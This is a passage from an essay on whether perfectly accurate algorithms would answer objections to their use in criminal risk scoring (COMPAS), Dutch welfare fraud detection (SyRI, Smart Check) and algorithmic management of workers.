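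Perfect accuracy would remove much of the need for appeals, but it wouldn't repair a bad institution or settle a political dispute. We may also learn little about a risk score's effects from its statistics. After Kentucky introduced risk assessments, white defendants benefited more than black defendants, though the scores were no more biased than the judges had been. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities. Within any one county, releases rose about equally for both groups. The complaint is still about fairness, but nobody could have found the disparity by auditing the algorithm.

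### Judges predict too

A defender of risk scores can answer that judges were already jailing people for predicted acts, and doing it badly. Under American bail law, judges have to predict what a defendant will do if released. Without COMPAS, they make that prediction from experience and instinct.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) measured how badly judges predict the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. They used the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a program to predict the same risk. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56% failed to appear in court and 63% committed other crimes.

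Deliberate leniency does not seem to fully explain why judges released these people. The researchers tested this by comparing strict and lenient judges, who get similar cases more or less by chance. If judges ranked defendants correctly by risk, a stricter judge would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, plus the riskiest of the rest. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have found all their extra detainees among the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group, and the rest were at lower risk.

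The researchers then simulated a policy of jailing people strictly in order of predicted risk. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from the conduct of similar defendants whom judges had released. In the 2018 version's figures, which Narayanan quotes, the policy cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

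In the New York data, though, "crime" means failing to appear in court, because state law told judges to consider only that risk. The program reduced other crimes as well, but missing a court date is much less serious than the word "crime" suggests, and there are cheaper remedies than jail. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, suggest helping defendants get to court. The simulation also assumes that judges follow the ranking. Judges do respond to advice, at least when it is lenient. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases, apparently because judges could point to the recommendation if a defendant they released did something terrible.

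The numbers seriously weaken the case for abolishing the scores while keeping the rest of the system. Someone who thinks it wrong to jail people for predicted acts should still prefer a system that does it 40% less often. Their objection therefore has to be to preventive detention itself, whether a judge or an algorithm makes the prediction.

### What a day in jail is worth

Kleinberg and colleagues leave it to society to decide how much jail to accept for a given gain in safety. American constitutional law gives little guidance. It allows detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty, but doesn't specify how to weigh them. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson put the question to ordinary people, asking how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a particular crime, and which of the two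 they would choose.

The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers differed little by race, sex or class. People who had been in jail or had been victims of crime gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that the responses just reflected fear of an unfamiliar place.

COMPAS falls far short of this standard. In one validation study, even people in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of a new arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty of these people for a month to prevent one such arrest. If the offence were an aggravated assault, detention would do about forty times as much harm as it averted.

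With a perfect predictor, the court would need to jail only one person to prevent one crime, but even that wouldn't justify every detention. The average stay in New York's jails was about two months. If each day counts the same, jailing a man for two months to prevent one burglary does as much harm as sixty burglaries. A month's detention to prevent an aggravated assault would do as much harm as it prevented. On these figures, a court with perfect foresight could justify long detention only to prevent very serious crimes. Detention for lesser crimes might be justified if the predictor also gave the date, so that the man had to spend just one night in a cell.

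Many people will reject the sums because they care more about the victim than about the suspect. Stevenson and Mayson reply that the law presumes suspects innocent and forbids punishing them before trial, so their suffering has to count in full. They concede that this is hard to accept when a suspect has credibly threatened somebody. A perfect predictor would make it even harder to accept, because the court would know the suspect was going to carry out the threat.

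Baughman (2024), in *Taming Dangerousness*, argues that liberty and safety do not conflict, and that neglecting defendants' right to liberty before trial has made crime more likely. If she is right, pretrial detention helps cause some of the crimes that courts hope to prevent.

### Jail for a crime that hasn't happened

An older objection is that the state may not lock up a responsible adult for something he hasn't done, however much good it would do. Narayanan, drawing on the scholars Antony Duff, Bernard Harcourt and Lucia Zedner, calls such detention "precrime". The worry is that it abandons the state's commitment to respecting people as responsible agents and replaces rehabilitation with keeping dangerous people out of the way.

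Treating someone as responsible means, roughly, leaving his choices to him and holding him to account for them afterwards. Quarantine doesn't violate this, since a person with an infectious disease may endanger others whatever he chooses. But jailing a man because he is going to choose robbery treats his choice like a disease to be contained, instead of leaving it to him.

A perfect predictor weakens this objection in one way. In the COMPAS example, thirty-nine of the forty people could truthfully say that they would have stayed out of that kind of trouble, but nobody jailed on a perfect prediction could say so. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the state should punish only past wrongs because this rule gives people as much freedom as a coercive legal system can. They can avoid state interference by obeying the law. Perfect prediction preserves much of this freedom, because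 everyone who would have obeyed the law is released, including a man who decides at his hearing to reform and would stick to it.

The defendant still loses the chance to act on that choice, and it isn't enough to reply that he would have misused it. A shopkeeper who knew for certain that his assistant would steal on Friday could lock the till, but he couldn't fairly dock her wages on Thursday. Courts describe pretrial detention as a precaution, like locking the till, but the people detained experience it as much closer to a penalty. Research that Narayanan cites compared pretrial detention with prison after conviction and called it "inextricably punitive".

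Better prediction also makes jail harder to justify. A court that knew exactly what a man was about to do could warn the victim, post an officer at the door or tell the man what it knew. If any of these would stop him, the court would have no good reason to jail him. That leaves only people whom nothing milder would stop. If such a man is going to kill somebody, his claim to be treated as a responsible agent looks weak beside the victim's life. The objection therefore still applies when predictions are perfectly accurate, but it is strongest for the minor crimes that fill most court dockets and weakest for murder.

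Even if someone could predict our choices perfectly, it seems we would still be responsible for them. You may know that an honest friend will return your wallet, and she still deserves credit when she does. If prediction did destroy responsibility, it would undermine punishing people for past crimes as much as detaining them for predicted ones.

Real tools are far from perfect. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 people online short descriptions of real defendants. The volunteers predicted who would reoffend within two years with 62% accuracy, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Wang and colleagues add that a simple formula using two pieces of information did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

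Better software might close part of this gap, but it can't use facts that don't exist yet. Wang and colleagues point out that some crimes happen on the spur of the moment. Whether a man gets into a fight next month may depend on who walks into the bar. The court's decision also affects the outcome, since a higher bail can make reoffending more likely. A perfect predictor would therefore have to predict what the defendant would do under every decision the judge could make. The defendant might also hear the forecast and try to defy it, so the predictor would have to account for that, or the court would have to keep the forecast from him.

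He also couldn't check the prediction in his own case. Once he was in jail, the predicted crime would not happen, and he could never show that he wouldn't have committed it if he had been free. Even if the predictor were never wrong, he would have to trust the people who jailed him about that.

### The score that nobody could explain

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The COMPAS risk assessment rated him high on all three of its scales. The judge told him he was "identified, through the COMPAS assessment, as an individual who is at high risk", and refused him probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

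Loomis appealed, partly because he couldn't find out how COMPAS had produced his scores. Northpointe regards the method as a trade secret. He could see the questions and answers about his record, including his twelve arrests, and could have corrected a mistake, but he couldn't learn how much each answer counted. His expert witness said that the sentencing court didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

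The Supreme Court of Wisconsin knew little more. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available". The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to submit a brief. The lawyers disagreed about whether the software treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men.

All seven judges nonetheless ruled against Loomis, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports. They held that he had been able to check the facts about his record and argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. They also ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes a score must warn that its method is secret, that it describes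 groups of offenders and not individuals, and that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

These limits protect defendants mainly through an instruction that judges give the score little weight. That is hard to reconcile with Loomis's own case, in which the trial judge cited his risk when refusing probation. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the supreme court accepted this. Albright's experiment concerned bail rather than sentencing, but it suggests that official recommendations can sway judges more than such assurances imply.

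In the earlier cases Loomis relied on, courts had let defendants see reports about themselves because nobody is in a better position to correct any errors. If that were the only reason, a perfect score would have answered Loomis's complaint. There would be nothing in it to correct, so a defendant would lose nothing if it were kept secret.

But a defendant may want to argue that a correct score shouldn't count against him. Judges also sentence people to punish them, and how likely someone is to reoffend doesn't determine how much punishment he deserves. Young offenders are often more likely to reoffend but deserve less punishment. Wisconsin's corrections department says that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if he has never been violent. Yet judges who override risk scores often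 do so because they think the young are less to blame. A defendant could make that argument even against a perfectly accurate score, but only if he knew that his youth had raised it.

### Sorting the objections

Wang and colleagues collect seven objections to predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They examined eight such tools, including COMPAS, and found at least some evidence that each objection applied to every tool. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a tool before anyone uses it. The table sorts the objections by whether perfect accuracy would answer them.

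| Objection | Would perfect accuracy answer it? |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | No |
| The tool predicts a stand-in, such as arrests, for what matters, such as crimes | Yes, if people agree on what matters |
| Developers train the tool on one population and courts use it on another | Yes |
| Nobody can predict social outcomes accurately | Yes, by assumption |
| The tool performs differently for different groups | Yes, but not the inequality behind the difference |
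| People can't effectively contest decisions | Only where they are contesting an error |
| People change their behaviour to suit the tool | Partly |

Most of these objections would lose much or all of their force if the tools were perfect, because Wang and colleagues set out to show that such tools are less accurate, fair and efficient than their developers claim. For example, a perfect tool would avoid a problem with the Public Safety Assessment, another tool for decisions before trial. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build it, so courts detain too many people.

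The first objection would still hold. One defendant may miss court because he has fled, and another because he has no way to get there. A judge with a perfect forecast that both will be absent still wouldn't know which of them needs a lift. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe ways to predict the effect of an intervention rather than what will happen without it. A system that did this perfectly would be more useful, but somebody would still have to decide which effects were worth having.

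Perfect accuracy wouldn't end all gaming either. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people need rough treatment to send them a message, and it is easy to guess which answer is better to give. Lying wouldn't affect a perfect prediction, but people could still have a reason to change their behavior to get a better score. American officials once considered allocating kidneys by how many years of life each patient would gain from a transplant. This would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of getting a new one. More accurate estimates wouldn't have removed that incentive.

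Wang and colleagues also imagine a state called West Dakota that drops its minimum driving age and licenses teenagers by predicted accident risk. Wealth predicts safety, families move house to improve their scores, and teenagers who pass grow careless. Perfect prediction would remove the mistakes, but it wouldn't help parents who need to know whether their daughter can drive to school next year. Everyone can read an age limit and plan around it, and voters can argue about whether sixteen is too young. Under West Dakota's system, families have to wait for the state's prediction, and a teenager who fails has no rule to read or dispute.

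When a court adopts COMPAS, it lets a private company set part of its policy by deciding what to predict and what counts as high risk. Greater accuracy wouldn't give the public more say in those choices, and it might well give them less, because officials would find it easier to present the score as a fact that left nothing to discuss. Wang and colleagues mention this objection only briefly, because they were testing the tools against the developers' own claims.

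### Advice or decision?

Several American states had written risk assessment into law by the time of the Loomis ruling. Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider it, Ohio had ordered its prison department to choose a single tool, and Pennsylvania was to adopt one to help set sentences. COMPAS was still in use in 2023, when Wang and colleagues chose it for their study. Researchers continue to propose new tools. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) sets out a plan to forecast reoffending from Britain's Police National Computer, which records convictions across the country. It cites Pennsylvania in support, where forecasts influenced parole decisions and reduced violent and non-violent crime. It also reports that a tool at a New York prison wrongly denied parole to people at low risk.

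In the American cases described here, the score is formally advice and a judge makes the decision. Narayanan's 2026 chapter recommends keeping it that way for now, but he complains that many developers don't make clear whether their tools should help officials or replace them. He describes a pattern of vendors promising full automation and then, when errors come to light, pointing to fine print requiring a human to make every final decision.

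## Welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities have used risk scores to choose which people on benefits to investigate for fraud. As with COMPAS, officials make the final decision, and no one goes to jail because of a high score. But many of the people investigated live on their benefits, and they may have to wait for them, get less or pay some back.

### The childcare benefits scandal

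The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. It used an algorithm to give claims a risk score, and not being a Dutch citizen could raise it. Officials then checked the highest-scoring claims by hand. They also found suspects by cruder methods, such as investigating a childminding agency and stopping payments to the parents who used it.

According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), written for MIT Technology Review, nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations pushed families into debt and some into poverty, and in 2021 the whole government resigned.

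Parents couldn't find out why officials had picked them or, often, what they were supposed to have done wrong. Some who asked for their files got blacked-out pages. Narayanan uses the scandal as his example of accusing people of fraud without giving them a chance to appeal. The parents had a formal right to appeal, but for years the highest administrative court agreed with the tax authority that the law left no room for leniency. A mother who had paid slightly less than her own share of the childcare bill could have to repay the whole year's allowance.

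A perfect detector would have cleared everyone who had done nothing wrong, but it wouldn't have helped that mother. She had underpaid, so she would still have owed a ruinous sum for a small mistake. Her complaint is about the repayment rule, so an appeal could help her only if the court was willing to question that rule.

### SyRI

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or System Risk Indication) combined different public bodies' records on the same people to look for fraud. The Hague District Court (2020), whose judgment ended SyRI, describes several forerunners, including a project that began in 2005. Officials in that project used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on welfare in 65 municipalities.

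From 2014, the law let two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, ask the minister of social affairs to run SyRI for a joint project. The website OpenGlobalRights counts 17 categories of data that the bodies could supply, including records of people's work, fines, taxes, property and housing. A foundation replaced the names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. If someone's combined records looked suspicious, the minister could send the bodies a "risk report", meaning the person was worth investigating.

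The bodies could use a risk report for up to two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it too. Nobody had to notify the person it described. She could find out by asking to see the register of reports, but she would have needed a reason to suspect she was in it. Between 2008 and 2014, officials used SyRI or one of its forerunners in 22 anti-fraud projects. Of the 21 they completed, 19 focused on particular neighbourhoods. The minister said this was meant to improve living conditions there.

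Civil society organisations and two writers sued the state, and the main Dutch trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which Thompson and Carlo later relied on in London. The claimants didn't need to show that SyRI had ever flagged an innocent person, because the court was reviewing the law and not the system's results.

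A University of Antwerp summary says the judges regarded fighting fraud as an essential task of the state that could justify using a wide range of data. But they held that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. Their main reasons, according to IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, were that the system was too opaque, collected too much data and had purposes that were not specific enough. The government hadn't published the risk model. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the government also refused to give the court meaningful information about how SyRI drew its inferences, and that the judges weren't persuaded this secrecy was necessary.

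The court also held that a risk report significantly affects a person even if no penalty follows, according to a case summary by the human rights network ESCR-Net (2020). Privacy First, one of the claimants, stresses that the court found that SyRI intruded on the private life of everyone whose data it analysed, including the people it cleared.

Some of this reasoning depends on the possibility of error. The judges worried that SyRI might discriminate against people in poor neighbourhoods and that nobody outside the government could check. That worry would disappear if everyone knew the system was perfect, but the objections to the amount of data and the vague purposes would remain. The state would still combine an innocent family's tax, work and housing records to look for an offence, and never tell them. The London judges in *Thompson* didn't have to decide whether an intrusion like this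 was worth it.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam set out in 2019 to build a system without these faults. Dutch welfare offices already had a reputation for prying. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, learned that a neighbour who worked at the local welfare office had been secretly recording a male friend's visits to her. The office cut her benefits, and she had to go to court to get them back. Until 2007 Amsterdam sent investigators to every applicant's home.

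Caseworkers now pick out applications that look doubtful. Investigators can then demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. The new system, Smart Check, was meant to replace caseworkers in choosing whom to investigate. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says that the main aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

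Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 factors, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that shows how each factor contributes to the score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. According to *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation of the Dutch for "worth investigating"), the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

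The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of those cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the label was partly a matter of opinion.

The city also chose a fairness standard: the system should wrongly flag the same share of each group, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly. The first version of the system did not meet this standard.

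| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's standard) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures the model treated foreigners worse, and on the last it treated Dutch people worse, much like the lender's score for groups A and B. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers were biased too, but they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

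The engineers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those of people with Western nationalities and less to those of people with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This nearly closed the gap between the two groups by the city's own standard, but it widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong and made things worse for full-time parents.

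In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it. It was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city had set the threshold for flagging applications too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal of the bias.

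In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Its manager had wanted another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, complains that the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured.

### If Smart Check had worked

If Smart Check had flagged every application with an error that affected the benefit, and no others, the city would have left alone more than half of the people it now investigates. If the model had also shown what each error was, the city would hardly have needed to investigate the rest. It could have written to an applicant about a savings account she had forgotten to declare, before paying her money she would have to return. That would be much better than sending an investigator to count the toothbrushes in her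 bathroom.

The privacy objection would also be much weaker than it was for SyRI. People who ask for public money have to show that they qualify, and Smart Check used only their applications, the city's benefit files and the population register.

Even so, the city would be looking for mistakes only among people who had asked it for help. Its fairness standard compared men with women and Dutch people with foreigners, but everyone in the comparison was applying for welfare. If officials examine these applicants much more closely than companies that claim subsidies, for example, the applicants have a complaint that this standard doesn't cover. Even a detector that caught every overpayment would do nothing for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed the project, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm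 to find them.

The applicants would also have had little say. In late 2021, Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, 15 people who included welfare recipients and their advocates. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, says they wanted to know whether the system would help or hurt them. They persuaded the city to use fewer factors and to drop age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They considered it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

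The city went ahead anyway. It told its elected council about the pilot only in the month the pilot was due to start, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council "was being informed" rather than asked. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, a page on a city website, now credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but doesn't mention that the Participation Council wanted the project stopped. In January 2024 the elected council abolished the Participation Council. The city government's official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) says that an evaluation had found the arrangement wasn't working properly and that a new one would follow.

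Perfect accuracy would have answered part of the Participation Council's case, because scoring everybody to find the 3% looks much less disproportionate if the other 97% never notice. But van der Vliet and other advocates also objected to benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and to the duty to report every change in a person's circumstances. A perfect Smart Check would have enforced that duty more thoroughly. Amsterdam could do little about the penalties because, according to its spokesperson, national law "obliges municipalities to punish".

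### Rule by automation

An applicant might still prefer the machine to the caseworker, and republicans have a reason to agree with her. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that anyone who objects to having a master, even a kind one, should welcome automated government. They use "rule by automation" to mean any process that replaces officials' discretion in applying the law, whether or not it involves a computer.

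Sparks and Jayaram start from a gap in the republican case for the rule of law. Officials have to interpret laws to apply them, and an official with room for judgment has some power over the people he applies them to. Pettit thinks this power is acceptable under the democratic control he requires of any state, as long as people also have good grounds to trust the officials and can accept the reasons behind the laws. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that these conditions are enough. Suppose a democracy lets the police search anyone they reasonably suspect. The standard is vague and courts tend to defer to the officer, so whether he searches you still depends largely on him.

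They argue that automation reduces domination in three ways. First, an automated system has no will or intentions, so it can't dominate anyone. (They set aside very advanced AI that might have something like a will.) Second, it follows rules without discretion, so its decisions are consistent, and predictable if the rules are public. Third, its decisions can't depend on mood or on whether someone was deferential enough.

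The last of these is the most convincing in the Dutch cases. Grumböck lost her benefits because an official who lived nearby took an interest in her visitors. A computer that processed only her application would have had no information about them, and her benefits wouldn't have depended on staying on good terms with an official. Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and nobody had tried to correct this. A perfect version of Smart Check would have no biases, although the real one learned from caseworkers' past decisions and had biases of its own.

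The argument about discretion fits these cases less well. Sparks and Jayaram quote Frank Lovett, who says that public rules let people know where they stand and make plans. SyRI's risk model was secret, so nobody could plan around it. In the childcare scandal, officials and judges applied the repayment rule with almost no discretion, which is close to rule by automation in the broad sense. The mother who had underpaid by a little got a consistent decision, but she needed an official with the power to make an exception.

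The software has no will, but people with wills still carry out the investigations. SyRI and Smart Check only selected people for investigation. An applicant flagged by Smart Check still faced the same investigators, with the same right to come to her door. Sparks and Jayaram could answer that the city should automate those steps too, and a perfect system might make that possible.

Somebody would still have to write the rules, and Sparks and Jayaram consider the objection that automated systems are only tools that carry out their designers' will. They reply that it is better to be subject to a designer's general decision than to an official's decision about you in particular. This is a real advantage, because whoever set Smart Check's threshold at 0.56 couldn't use it to punish Grumböck for having a boyfriend. General rules are also easier to inspect, and reporters could examine Smart Check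 far more closely than they could have examined the reasoning of dozens of caseworkers.

But the people who write the rules gain power as caseworkers lose it. A caseworker who distrusts single mothers can harm only those whose applications she handles, and a colleague may be more generous. A change to the threshold affects every applicant in the city at once, and no caseworker can soften its effect.

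Sparks and Jayaram accept that automation alone doesn't control this second power, and they set three conditions. The people's representatives, or officials acting for them, must introduce the system. Citizens must be able to contest its decisions by appealing to a person or another automated system. The system must give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A bank's loan algorithm fails all three conditions if customers can't challenge it and it merely encodes the bankers' interests. Hamilton, who thinks AI threatens republican freedom, sees no conflict with their argument, because he wants the developers of algorithms to be accountable to the people affected.

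The childcare algorithm failed at least two of these conditions, because it counted foreign citizenship against parents and they had no effective way to contest the consequences. Parliament had passed the SyRI law, but people couldn't contest a risk report they didn't know about. Smart Check came closest to meeting the conditions, since its factors were public and fairly ordinary and the officials who ran it answered to an elected council. But the council never voted on it, and a successful appeal against a decision wouldn't have undone an unnecessary home visit. Sparks and Jayaram point out that a first decision has consequences even if someone later reverses it.

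They also discuss a rival view of domination that would undercut their case. Some republicans think that laws or institutions dominate people by giving them a lower status, even if no particular person has power over them. If that is right, the absence of a will does not matter, and an automated system that treats people on welfare as suspects could dominate them as much as a caseworker does.

Finally, Sparks and Jayaram admit some unease about a machine that sends people to prison, even if every sentence is just. They suggest we lose something when there is no official to blame or resent, because officials who feel our resentment are in a small way answerable to us. Henk Kroon, who helps people on welfare in Amsterdam, fears that officials will "hide themselves behind digital walls". The loss matters most when a decision is wrong or harsh, since someone who gets a correct letter about a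 forgotten savings account may not mind having no official to resent.

### Notice, reasons, appeal and a say

The usual safeguard for systems like these is a human who can overrule them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews 41 policy documents and finds that 14 emphasise officials' discretion. That discretion might catch errors, but a perfect system makes none. Overruling such a system would restore caseworkers' power over applicants without giving applicants any control over the rules.

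Telling people that a system has flagged them helps more, because they can't question a suspicion they don't know about. Notice would have removed much of SyRI's secrecy. It may also alert a few people who are committing fraud, so a government could reasonably delay it until an investigation ends. A public register is a weaker form of notice, since people can learn from it that a system exists but not whether it has flagged them. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, wants the government to make its algorithm register compulsory and publish the assessments of each system's impact.

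Applicants need reasons even when the system is right, because they may accept a finding but dispute what should follow from it, as a young defendant with a correct COMPAS score might. The mother who underpaid needed to know that she was losing a year's allowance over a small shortfall so that she could argue that the penalty was disproportionate.

People can make that argument only in a court that has the power to consider it. An appeal that can only correct factual errors, like the one the mulching company offers, is useless against a system that makes none. In the SyRI case, by contrast, organisations acting for the people affected could challenge the whole programme, and the judges struck down the law behind it.

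Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, propose involving affected people earlier, before designers settle on a technical solution, so that they can help turn broad values such as privacy into specific requirements. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council helped choose the algorithm's factors, but only after the city had decided to use an algorithm to look for faulty applications. Participation that starts this late can improve a system but can't redirect the effort towards, for example, finding people who are missing out on benefits.

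This doesn't mean the Participation Council should have had a veto. Other residents pay for welfare and have a legitimate interest in who receives it, and the council's 15 members can't speak for all of them. The elected council could have voted on Smart Check after reading the Participation Council's letter. Only about 35,000 people in Amsterdam are on welfare, so they would lose some of those votes, and they therefore also need courts that can do what the judges in The Hague did.

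## Software that manages workers

*Algorithmic management* means using software to do a supervisor's work, such as assigning tasks, setting pay, monitoring performance and disciplining people. Smart Check would have scored a welfare application once, whereas a ride-hailing driver is subject to a new automated decision every few minutes, and a single decision can end the driver's income. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Warehouses and call centres manage ordinary employees in similar ways.

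### A driver and a warehouse worker

Yusuf, an imaginary driver, works for a ride-hailing app. When someone nearby requests a trip, the software may choose him, set the pay and show him an offer, which he has a few seconds to accept. It records his route, how often he turns trips down and his passenger ratings. If his record looks bad enough, the software suspends his account and stops sending him offers.

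Suspensions like this have happened. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber temporarily suspended drivers when its software classified them as having taken detours to inflate fares or accepted trips they didn't mean to complete. The authority said Uber also used computers to permanently remove some drivers with low ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which received the drivers' complaint, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human took part in these decisions. Uber is appealing. It denies that it ever automated permanent removals and says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

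Marta, who is also imaginary, collects orders in a warehouse. A handheld scanner directs her to the next shelf and logs the time of every scan. The software uses these times to calculate how many items she picks per hour and how long she goes between scans. If she falls below the standard, her supervisor gets a message, and she will lose her job if the supervisor gets enough of them.

### When every measurement is true

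Real systems make serious mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli, of Human Rights Watch, cite the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers later cleared their names. If the answers are accurate, roughly one respondent in seven lost access to work over something they hadn't done, a mistake that a perfect system would not have made.

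Suppose, then, that the software recorded Yusuf's detours and Marta's pauses correctly and applied the same rules to everyone. In 2020, a court in Bologna considered a somewhat similar rule at Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A striking rider really had missed work, and the system treated him just like a rider who had overslept. The court ruled that this unlawfully penalised workers. The striker needed a rule that took account of why he was absent, not a more accurate attendance record. But if the system recorded the reasons for absences, the company would then know who was ill and who went on strike.

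Marta's problem is the standard she has to meet. The scanner can show that she picked 92 items in an hour, but not whether 100 is a reasonable number to demand. If the company sets the standard at a speed that only the fastest quarter of its staff can reach, the other three-quarters will fail, and every report of their failure will be correct. Precise measurement also removes the slack that made an older rule bearable. A supervisor who walked past twice an hour wouldn't have noticed Marta resting her back for a minute.

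Schleifer, Galinsky and Pan studied data-entry work with a required typing speed. Among people who consistently missed it, mood and muscular discomfort worsened more over the working day under electronic monitoring than without it. The effect was clearer in people who came close to the required speed than in those far below it. A company could reduce this harm by setting a standard that people can meet, but better measurement wouldn't make the company set one.

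Accurate prediction could lower Yusuf's pay. Suppose the app now offers every driver €12 for a certain trip. A new version predicts the lowest sum each driver will accept and offers that. Yusuf, whose rent is due on Friday, gets €9, while a driver with savings still gets €12. The prediction is correct and the company applies the same rule to both drivers, but Yusuf would be better off if the company had less data about him. The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls paying people differently for similar work on the basis of such data "algorithmic wage discrimination".

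Employers have always given orders and checked whether people followed them, and an accurate record protects workers too. Marta can prove that she met the standard, and her supervisor can't save the easy shelves for his friends. If the standard is too high, she can complain, as workers did long before there were scanners. These points answer an objection to the scanner itself. But the company still chooses the standard, the pay rule and the penalty, and a better record makes all three easier to enforce.

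### Does monitoring itself do damage?

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments on whether people react differently to monitoring by software and by a person. In the first, 107 people recalled a time they had been monitored by each. They remembered having less autonomy under the software, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation.

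The next two experiments were more realistic. Students on a video call thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was an account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, everyone got the same message saying they weren't producing enough ideas. Later, working alone, the 81 students who thought an AI was judging them produced an average of 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 for the 76 monitored by a person. Almost 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the other group.

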